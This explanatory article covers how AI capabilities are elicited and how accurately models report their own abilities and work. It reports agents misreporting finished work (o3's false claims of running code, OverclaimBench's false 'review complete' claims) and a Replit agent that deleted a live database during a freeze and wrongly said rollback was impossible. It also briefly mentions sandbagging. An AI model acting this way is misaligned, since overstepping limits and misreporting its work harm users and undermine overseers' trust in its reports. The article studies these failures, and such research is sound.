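# What an AI model says it can do and what it can be shown to do: self-reports and capability elicitation

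## Models, chatbots and agents: what a capability test measures

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can answer questions, translate, write computer code and do other work with language. One common way to learn what such a model can do is to ask it. Its answer is a self-report, which is a model's own statement about its abilities, tools, limits or finished work. Another common way is to give the model tasks and count how many it completes. The results often differ, and the count also depends on the test conditions. The same model may fail a task in a chat window but complete it when it can run programs and try again. Capability elicitation is the effort to get the best possible performance from a trained model through prompts (the text a model receives), tools, surrounding software, additional computing or further training.

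Users need to know what a model can do so they can decide which tasks to give it and how closely to check the results. Researchers need to know how far a failed test supports a general statement about AI. Developers need good tests partly so they can adopt new models quickly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of checking. Regulators also need to know what models can do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the mission of a state body for testing advanced models, argues that governments can develop effective policy only if they understand the technology better.

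### Model, chatbot and agent

A model, a chatbot and an agent are different objects for a capability test and can get different scores, although the words are almost interchangeable in everyday use.

The model is the trained network itself, apart from any product or program around it. It takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, adds that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, explain that a model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time, and that small changes in wording can change the output greatly. Testers therefore often run a task several times. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial.

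A chatbot is a model that a company serves through a conversation product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer who combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface. The product usually adds its own instructions and settings. Its software also creates the chatbot's apparent memory of a conversation by sending the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one. Someone who tests a chatbot is therefore testing the model together with all of these additions.

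An agent is a model in a program that lets it act, see the result and act again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies the ability to act, with direct effects on other systems, as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. An agent acts through tools, which the model can call during a task, such as a command line, a code interpreter or web search. The program around the model, called the scaffold or often the harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Hugging Face also records a narrower usage, in which the scaffolding is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, format) and the harness is the part that calls the model, executes its tool calls and stops the run.

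### One turn of an agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI. Suppose that a user asks such an agent to fix a bug that makes a calendar program skip the last day of each month. One turn then runs as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the folder in which the agent is working, and the user's request.
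2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text; the model produces new tokens, and the software converts these back into text.
3. The model's output is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to run the calendar program's tests. The model cannot run anything itself. The scaffold runs the tests and adds their output, including any error messages, to the prompt.
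4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt to the model. The next output can make use of the error message: it may request the file with the faulty line, then an edit to that line, then another run of the tests.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can use in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version so that work can continue. The token budget is a separate limit, set by the tester, on how much text the model can read and write during one task. It serves as a measure of the compute (computing work) the model may use. An agent that uses up its budget stops, even if it is close to a solution.

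A chat-mode test omits the loop, so the model answers in text, usually once, without tools or feedback from an environment. In the calendar case, it would receive the bug report and perhaps the relevant code, then write a correction without learning whether the corrected program runs.

The two kinds of test also need to be marked differently. In a chat-mode test, the tester has only the answer to mark. An agent test produces both a final message and a changed environment, and Anthropic advises testers to keep the two apart. If an agent says it has booked a flight, that statement is a self-report, and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together, so the score applies to both.

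### A running example

Suppose a tester has a suite of 100 software bugs and a way to check whether a fix works. Before the test, the tester asks the model how many bugs it will fix, and it answers 80. It fixes 20 in a chat-mode test, 55 as an agent with a command line and the ability to run the program's tests, and 65 with the same scaffold and a larger token budget. That last result is the best anyone has obtained from the model on this suite.

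| Invented example | Bugs out of 100 | Compared with the best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The model's forecast | 80 | 15 too high |
| Chat-mode test | 20 | 45 too low |
| Agent | 55 | 10 too low |
| Agent with a larger token budget | 65 | the best demonstration |

In the table, the model's self-reported score of 80 overstates its best demonstrated score of 65 by 15 points. The chat test score of 20 understates that best score by 45 points. This second difference is an elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score in a given test and its score under better elicitation on the same tasks.

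Both errors apply to the same model. A manager who believes the forecast of 80 repairs will expect 15 more than the best result of 65, and a sceptic who tries the bugs in a chat window will see only 20 repairs and miss 45 that the model could have made. Averaging the forecast and the chat result gives 50, which is still 15 below the best result.

The size of the overstatement also depends on which set-up the forecast was about. The forecast was 60 points too high if the tester meant the chat window, and 25 points too high if the tester meant the agent with the smaller budget. A model may answer a question about its abilities in one set-up and do the work in another. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines the assumption that a model's answers reveal how an agent built on it will behave. This assumption holds only if behaviour is unaffected by the differences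 in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing between the model answering questions and the agent. The paper concerns safety rather than skill, and its evidence is preliminary by its own account, but asking a chatbot how well it would do as an agent relies on the same inference. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate such forecasts are.

### Why a fair score is a lower bound

Capability, as the term applies to the bug suite, is what a model can do under some stated set of conditions. Write S(c) for the share of tasks that the model solves under set-up c, where c covers the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and the token budget. Let C be the set of all set-ups open to a particular user or tester. The capability relative to C is then the highest score that any of them would produce:

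capability(C) = max S(c), over all c in C

A tester tries only some of the set-ups in C, so the best score they find may be lower than the maximum but cannot be higher. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and the 65 in the example means "at least 65".

Evaluators often treat their own results as lower bounds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares scaffolds on tasks that require an agent loop, reports that the evaluation organisation METR considers its published figures reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which studied larger token budgets with a single, fairly simple scaffold, gives a similar caution about its results.

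The argument depends on a fair test. The score can exceed the real capability if the checking program accepts fixes that do not work, or if the model's training data included the bugs and their solutions. Chance also matters if the tester wants to generalise from the 65 bugs the agent fixed to its success rate on similar bugs. If the 100 bugs tested are a random sample from a larger population of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval for the success rate in that population runs from roughly 56% to 74%.

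If the test is fair, the forecast of 80 overstates what the model can do on this suite by at most 15 points, while the chat score understates it by at least 45. If a better scaffold raised the best demonstration from 65 to 72, the forecast would be only 8 points too high and the chat score would be 52 points too low.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability by average performance rather than the best case. It counts a capability as present when the average, over a range of similar questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. This definition guards against lucky results and suits someone who wants to know what an ordinary user will get. But an average depends on which test conditions are included. The mean of the three tests in the example is about 47 bugs, and adding a second chat test with the same score of 20 would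 lower it to 40, although the model would be no less able. The maximum is the better measure of what a model can be brought to do, provided that the tester can repeat the result.

The lower bound also explains why "the model did not fix this bug in this set-up" is a much weaker statement than "the model cannot fix this bug". The second is a claim about every set-up in C, including those that nobody has tried. Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion under particular constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. In its example, a model cannot answer a test in the required format but may still show competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The paper also warns that one success does not establish a capacity.

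Failures often have mundane causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists random instability in the output, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer, and concludes that a single failed item does not establish why the model failed. In Anthropic's experience, when the strongest models fail a task in every one of many trials, the task itself is most often broken.

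The weaker statement easily turns into the stronger one when it is repeated. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical but typical case. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, with no worked examples, reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that "AI" fails, and a doctor who reads either one reasonably concludes that the technology cannot diagnose. From an audit of published evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI as a category instead of the models tested. They add that they do not know whether a stronger model with tools would have passed, and a low score in a weak set-up does not settle this either way.

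### Ability and tendency

A model may also fail at something well within its ability because it tends to do something else. The technical word for such a tendency is propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, separate the two mathematically. For a capability they use a standard formula from the theory of human testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

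Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and more ability always raises that chance. With a propensity, success is likely only within a band, so too much or too little of the propensity lowers the chance.

In one of their examples, a system that prefers red objects has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, it fails only if the preference is much stronger. Either failure would come from the preference for red, not from an inability to compare numbers.

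In the bug suite, a chatbot told to keep every answer short might leave out half of a long correction, and a model that tends to refuse security-related requests might refuse to fix some of the bugs. Both would lower the score of 20 for reasons other than programming skill. A more troubling possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a capability test.

A model's tendencies can matter as much to safety as its abilities. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, and finds that this is largely unconnected to what they can do. More capable models were not inherently safer under pressure. A capability score therefore cannot replace a measurement of how a model tends to behave, and good behaviour in ordinary use is poor evidence that a dangerous ability is missing.

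### The usual elicitation techniques

An evaluator who suspects that a score is too low has several ways to raise it without changing the underlying model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which introduces a checklist for such work, names five:

- Prompts can encourage the model to plan or to break a task into smaller parts.
- Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet let the model calculate, look things up and test its own work.
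- The evaluator can generate several candidate answers and select the best.
- An agent scaffold can guide the model through repeated rounds of decisions and corrections.
- Several copies of the model can criticise one another's answers or debate them.

Further training on the type of task is another way to elicit a capability, although it changes the model itself. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or a similar intervention can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training.

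The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A low score on a quick automated test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Such tests, which the institute described as broad but shallow when it was called the AI Safety Institute, can still show where to look more closely.

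The appropriate amount of elicitation depends on who would be using the model. Malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget, and the Institute uses elicitation experiments to judge what a model could do for each kind of user. In the formula, each kind of user has a different set C, so the same model can have a different capability relative to each.

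## Asking the model what it can do

When a tester asks a model whether it can fix a certain bug, the model generates its answer like any other text, from what it learned in training and from the prompt. It has no separate list of its abilities to look up. Whether the answer is right therefore depends largely on what the training text and the prompt contain about that ability. Some experiments find that introspection, meaning knowledge a model draws from its own internal states, also contributes slightly.

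### Where the answer comes from

A model's training text can only describe language models that existed before its training ended. A model trained on years of articles about chatbots that could not browse the web or multiply large numbers may claim those limits as its own, even if it has neither. Advertising and fiction about AI can instead lead it to overstate its abilities. Training on so much human writing also makes a model good at sounding introspective. Ackerman (2025) argues in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that a model can assemble a convincing reply from the introspective texts in its training data, and calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports".

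Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. These examples can teach it a name, a maker and stock disclaimers such as "I cannot open files". In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) discuss the sentence "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". Even when this is true, the model probably got it from fine-tuning examples or the prompt, so a correct answer is not evidence of introspection. A model may also keep repeating a disclaimer that is no longer true, such as saying that it cannot open files after the developer has connected a file reader to the product.

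Only the system prompt, which a product's operator places before the conversation, and the list of tools describe the present set-up, and they can mislead too. A listed tool may be broken or lack the permissions it needs, and an instruction may discourage the use of a tool that works. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, noticed that Claude Opus 5 seemed to hand work to subagents, which are other agents it can start, only when a user explicitly asked. They point to a July 2026 bug report in which a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, describes a built-in instruction to that effect. Someone who watched Opus 5 in ordinary use could have concluded that it was unable to delegate.

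When neither the training nor the prompt settles the question, the model still produces an answer, and the most likely answer is often what a person in the same position would say. For example, a model that has read a stack of documents in under a minute may wrongly report that the work took all afternoon, as it would have for a person.

A model also cannot learn from training what a scaffold built later will let it do. Suppose the model in the invented bug suite finished training in January and an engineer wrote its scaffold in June. The model could not have learned in training that it would fix 55 bugs in that scaffold, because nobody had run the experiment yet. It can guess from descriptions of earlier scaffolds, but so could anyone else who read them. A developer can reduce the problem by training the model inside the scaffold it will be sold with, but customers later build others.

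### Tools, abilities and finished work

A model's statements about itself differ in how easily someone can check them, and in how far they deserve belief before anyone does.

| Subject of the statement | Example | What settles it | Trust before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present tools and settings | "I can run commands here" | The prompt, the product's documentation and a trial call | Fairly high if the prompt covers the point, otherwise low |
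| General ability | "I can fix this kind of bug" | Results on a sample of such tasks | Low |
| Work just done | "I ran the tests and they pass" | The log of tool calls and the changed files | Low after long or difficult tasks |

Statements about general ability are the hardest to check because no document contains the answer. They still carry some information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but most could rank tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. Reports on finished work are often wrong, although they should be more reliable because the agent's log is usually still in its context window when it writes them.

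### The Replit rollback

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of a project, would not work. In a 19 July post preserved by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, but that the rollback worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts Lemkin got the data back after the agent had told him he could not.

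The agent under-claimed what a tool could do, and a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. Lemkin could also have checked the statement without the agent's help. According to a passage quoted in The Stack, apparently from Replit's documentation, a rollback also covers database changes. The passage is about the development environment, while the deleted data belonged to the live product, so it was a good reason to try a rollback but not proof that one would work.

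According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or did not know about the recovery options. The agent also said that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. This explanation is also a self-report. The log of the agent's commands could show what it did, but not whether anything like panic was the cause. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database.

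### False reports of finished work

Over-claiming is better documented. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code although it had no means of running any. The model's list of tools was enough to refute such a claim. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced o3's false statements about its own actions to training, where graders (the systems that score a model's attempts) had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful.

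An agent that does have the tools can still misreport what it did with them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle requests such as refunds and cancelled reservations. It used text patterns to classify the agents' closing messages. In 35.6% of the runs, the agent claimed to have completed the action. In 43.5% it acknowledged that it had not, for example by passing the customer to a human, and the other 20.9% were ambiguous.

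Smyth and colleagues tested what happens when the work is long and dull but feasible. In their test suite, OverclaimBench, they prompt a coding agent to review a collection of files and report how it scoped its review. The collection is a software team's backlog, a set of mathematical proofs, a billing service, a cloud configuration or a payments service about to ship, and it fits into each model's context window. After each run, a program checks the record of tool calls and counts a file as covered if even one line unique to that file reached the agent or one of its subagents.

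In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It explicitly and falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of misleading reports, which includes both false claims and failures to mention the gap, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

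The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew to look again.

In a further experiment, the researchers told some agents to use subagents and forbade others to. Delegation increased the number of complete reviews, but 83–100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model. Subagents add another layer of self-report, since the main agent may have no evidence that a subagent read a file beyond the subagent's own claim. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in its documentation that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

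These rates describe demanding reviews, not agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues built large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. They also used another Claude model to classify the reports.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the better figure for ordinary work. The researchers took reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each one with the agent's earlier messages and tool records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not fully support. Some of the unsupported claims may have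 happened to be true.

The percentages measure different things. Yang and colleagues counted unfaithful reports among all reports, including those on good work. Advani counted claims of success among failed runs only. The 52.8% from OverclaimBench is a share of incomplete reviews. Explicit false claims occurred in 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs. That this is close to 37.24% is a coincidence, because the tasks and the standards for a false claim were different.

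Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn after a user challenged it. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of them. In one case, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said that they would now exist before any other part of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, so the edit had no effect. Resolving such problems took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent working time.

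Smyth and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to over-claim. If a grader sees only the final message, a confident report of success can earn as much reward as success itself, and an honest report of a gap may earn less. Another possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, and the difference would appear only later, on tasks where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. The o3 case fits the first one, and OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading.

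### Evidence for and against introspection

Binder and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether models have any knowledge of themselves beyond what they repeat from training or the prompt. They count a model as having introspected on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data, does not.

Researchers asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its output would be if it continued the words "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Before fine-tuning, models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same examples, so that two models were trying to predict the behaviour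 of one.

On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More examples did not close the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training that contained no questions about the model itself. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

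Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates the start of its answer and uses that to predict the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed for longer outputs. Models could not predict the length of their responses, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character better than the simple guess. The training did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge either. Fixing a bug can take an agent dozens of steps, far more than writing a film review, so the method seems even less likely to work there.

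Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object to comparing Llama with GPT-4o. The two models are very different, so Llama may be hard for GPT-4o to predict even if Llama has no special access to itself. A fairer test would replace GPT-4o with a model almost identical to Llama. They also doubt that a skill that appears only after fine-tuning is good evidence about ordinary models.

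Their own test used grammar, where a model's knowledge can be measured without asking it anything. Take the invented pair "The cats sleep" (S₁) and "The cats sleeps" (S₂). A model assigns a probability to each sentence, and the difference

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

shows which one it is more likely to write. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. If model A can introspect, its replies should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of model B, even when B is nearly identical, for instance the same design trained from a different random starting point.

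Across 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, a model's replies predicted the preferences of a close relative about as well as its own. The models had understood the questions, since they did well on the grammar by either method. But the two methods often gave different answers for the same model, with an agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave no evidence of introspection either.

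Both studies can be right. Song and colleagues tested models without further fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues also found almost no evidence of introspection before they fine-tuned theirs. Song's objection weakens the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but it applies less well to the experiment in which GPT-4o's predictions followed a change in its own behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions in that experiment were still wrong almost two-thirds of the time.

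Both studies depend on what a model says about itself. Ackerman avoided this with a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. Ackerman first shows the model how the teammate did on 50 other questions. The model never has to state its confidence, but it needs some measure of it to play well.

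Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions, and its teammate gets 60% of any selection right. If the model passes every question to its teammate, the team gets 60 right. If the model could tell exactly which questions it would get right, it would keep those 50 and pass on the rest, and the team would get 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80. A team score above 60 therefore requires some self-knowledge.

Ackerman tested 17 models, the newest from August 2025, on questions of science and general fact. Many of them delegated more often on questions they had failed in an earlier test, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's subject and length. The strongest partial correlation (the correlation left after these controls) was 0.3, so earlier success accounted for at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in the decisions. The best correlation was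 close to 0.5 when Ackerman used a finer measure of uncertainty, based on the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer.

The models made poor use of the self-knowledge they had. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than its stronger member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models delegated questions with numerical answers, even though they were relatively good at them. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on these experiments, found a general bias in others: Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, which is a form of under-claiming, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little.

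In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Several models changed their answers more often than when Ackerman told them only that the first answer had been lost. At best, they changed about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, none of the simpler strategies Ackerman considered, such as picking at random or choosing an implausible option, could explain the result on both sets of questions.

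Some models therefore have a weak sense of whether they can answer a short question, and in Ackerman's results newer models tended to have more of it. None of these experiments shows that a model can tell how well it would do over a long task or in a scaffold it has never used.

### Questions worth asking

A model is worth asking about its tools and settings because the answer takes seconds to test. The tester can compare it with the prompt, if the prompt is visible, and then request a harmless call such as listing the files in a folder. Claims that the model can't do something need testing too. After the Replit case, it is sensible to respond to "recovery is impossible" by reading the documentation and trying the recovery on a copy.

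After a task, specific questions are more useful than "Is it finished?". A user can ask an agent which files it read, which command ran the tests and exactly what that command output, then compare each answer with the log. Asking the agent to describe the scope of its work is not enough, since the prompts in OverclaimBench did so and most incomplete reviews were still misleading. Telling the model that an honest account matters can help. In a study of ways to make models more truthful, Anthropic found that such prompts were among the best techniques, along with fine-tuning against deception in general.

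Challenging the agent produces less evidence than it seems to, because an admission of error is another self-report, and models sometimes abandon an answer just because a user asks "Are you sure?". Yang and colleagues could not tell whether 56 of the 395 claims that agents had withdrawn were true, because the records did not show the true state of the work. Where the records exist, a second model can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report, the agent's log and a guide to common kinds of false claim. On 419 real reports, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, a score that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. With the same log but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 13 points lower.

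Questions about general ability are the least useful, and a short trial answers them better. In the invented bug suite, a tester could give the agent ten bugs chosen at random. It would fix five or six on average, with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. The trial would usually cast doubt on the model's forecast of 80, but it could not distinguish an agent that fixes 55% of the bugs from one that fixes 65%.

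## Measuring how well models predict their own success

To score a model's forecasts, a tester shows it a task and asks for the probability that it will succeed. The model then attempts the task in a separate session, and a program checks the result. After many tasks, the tester compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

Asking for the forecast in a separate session keeps it from influencing the attempt. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to predict how long a task would take them, and used a separate session because asking alongside the work could change how long an agent kept going. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can still solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before stating a probability. The tester then gets the model's opinion on a finished answer instead of a forecast. The question must also specify the set-up,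 such as the number of tool calls allowed.

Researchers first tried this on questions of fact. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, according to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper extends this measure to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". Unlike recalling the capital of France, fixing a bug takes a series of edits, commands and test runs, any of which can go wrong.

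### Level and ranking

Two measures summarise how good a set of forecasts is. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the share of tasks the model solved. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

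Suppose a model makes these forecasts for four tasks, and each task earns one dollar if the model solves it and costs one dollar if it fails.

| Invented task | Forecast | Result | Profit if accepted | Forecast minus 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Solved | +$1 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.8 | Solved | +$1 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.7 | Failed | −$1 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.6 | Failed | −$1 | 0.35 |

The average forecast is 0.75 and the model solved half of the tasks, so its overconfidence is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. There are four ways to pair a solved task with a failed one (A with C, A with D, B with C and B with D). The solved task has the higher forecast in all four, so the AUROC is 4/4 = 1. If the model had solved A and C instead, the solved task C would have had a lower forecast than the failed task B, and the AUROC would have been 3/4. The overconfidence would still have been 0.25.

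When a success earns as much as a failure loses, a task is worth accepting if its chance of success is above 0.5. All four forecasts are above 0.5, so a manager who believes them accepts every task and earns nothing. A manager who first subtracts 0.25 from each forecast accepts only A and B and earns two dollars. The subtraction leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so the AUROC is still 1. An evaluator can therefore correct the level of a model's forecasts without further input from the model, but this kind of correction cannot improve the ranking.

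The opposite case is a model that forecasts 0.5 for all four tasks. Its overconfidence is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its forecasts are no help in choosing between tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found something similar when agents forecast how long they would take to rebuild programs from their compiled versions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess around 90 minutes, whatever the program. Opus 4.8's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to its average time of 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 looked better calibrated mainly because its runs happened to last about as long as the usual guess.

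The forecast of 80 repairs in the invented bug suite is a single total, so the tester can use it only to measure overconfidence, which is 25 percentage points if the model was forecasting for the agent that fixed 55 bugs. To calculate an AUROC, the tester would need a separate forecast for each of the 100 bugs. The tester would then compare the forecasts within each pair of one solved and one failed bug, which gives 55 × 45 = 2,475 comparisons.

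### Forecasts on single programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues applied both measures to programming in three experiments published in December 2025. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt told the model to estimate its percentage chance of solving a task correctly in a single attempt, without solving it. It also warned that an error after a positive forecast would have very serious consequences. The model attempted each task separately from making the estimate.

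Every Llama, GPT and Claude model that the researchers tested predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most ranked the tasks better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking the tasks. Only the Claude models showed a trend as general ability increased. Their overconfidence fell and their AUROC appeared to rise, but most of them still ranked the tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models.

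In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. A correct solution earned one dollar, and a wrong one lost one dollar. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code and then learned whether the code was correct. Earlier contracts and results stayed in its context window. The researchers also told the model in the instructions that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

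The researchers drew the contracts from the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. Each sequence had nine contracts, and the researchers used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solved and failed tasks once, so half of all the contracts were for tasks the model had failed. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract, and nothing by declining them all. If it accepted only the contracts it could complete, it would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over a sequence of nine.

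Experience helped some models and not others. GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had lowered its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by becoming choosier, like the manager who subtracts 0.25, rather than by getting better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, though their AUROC improved only slightly. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the end.

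The probability a model states in such experiments may be unrelated to what it does. Barkan and colleagues checked this by testing whether each model accepted contracts when its forecast was above a certain threshold and declined them when it was below. The models did so quite consistently. They also behaved as if they were somewhat risk-averse, accepting contracts only at better than even odds. Their decisions were reasonable given their forecasts, but they lost money because the forecasts were too high.

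### Forecasts during longer tasks

The third experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model can better judge its chances of success after reading the code and trying a few things than after seeing only the task. It used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to resolve reported problems in existing software projects. The researchers ran five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 of its 500 tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a last estimate after submitting its work.

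Most of the models did not forecast better as they gained information. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on the ones they went on to fail. Models that used hidden reasoning forecast no better than the others, and some did worse.

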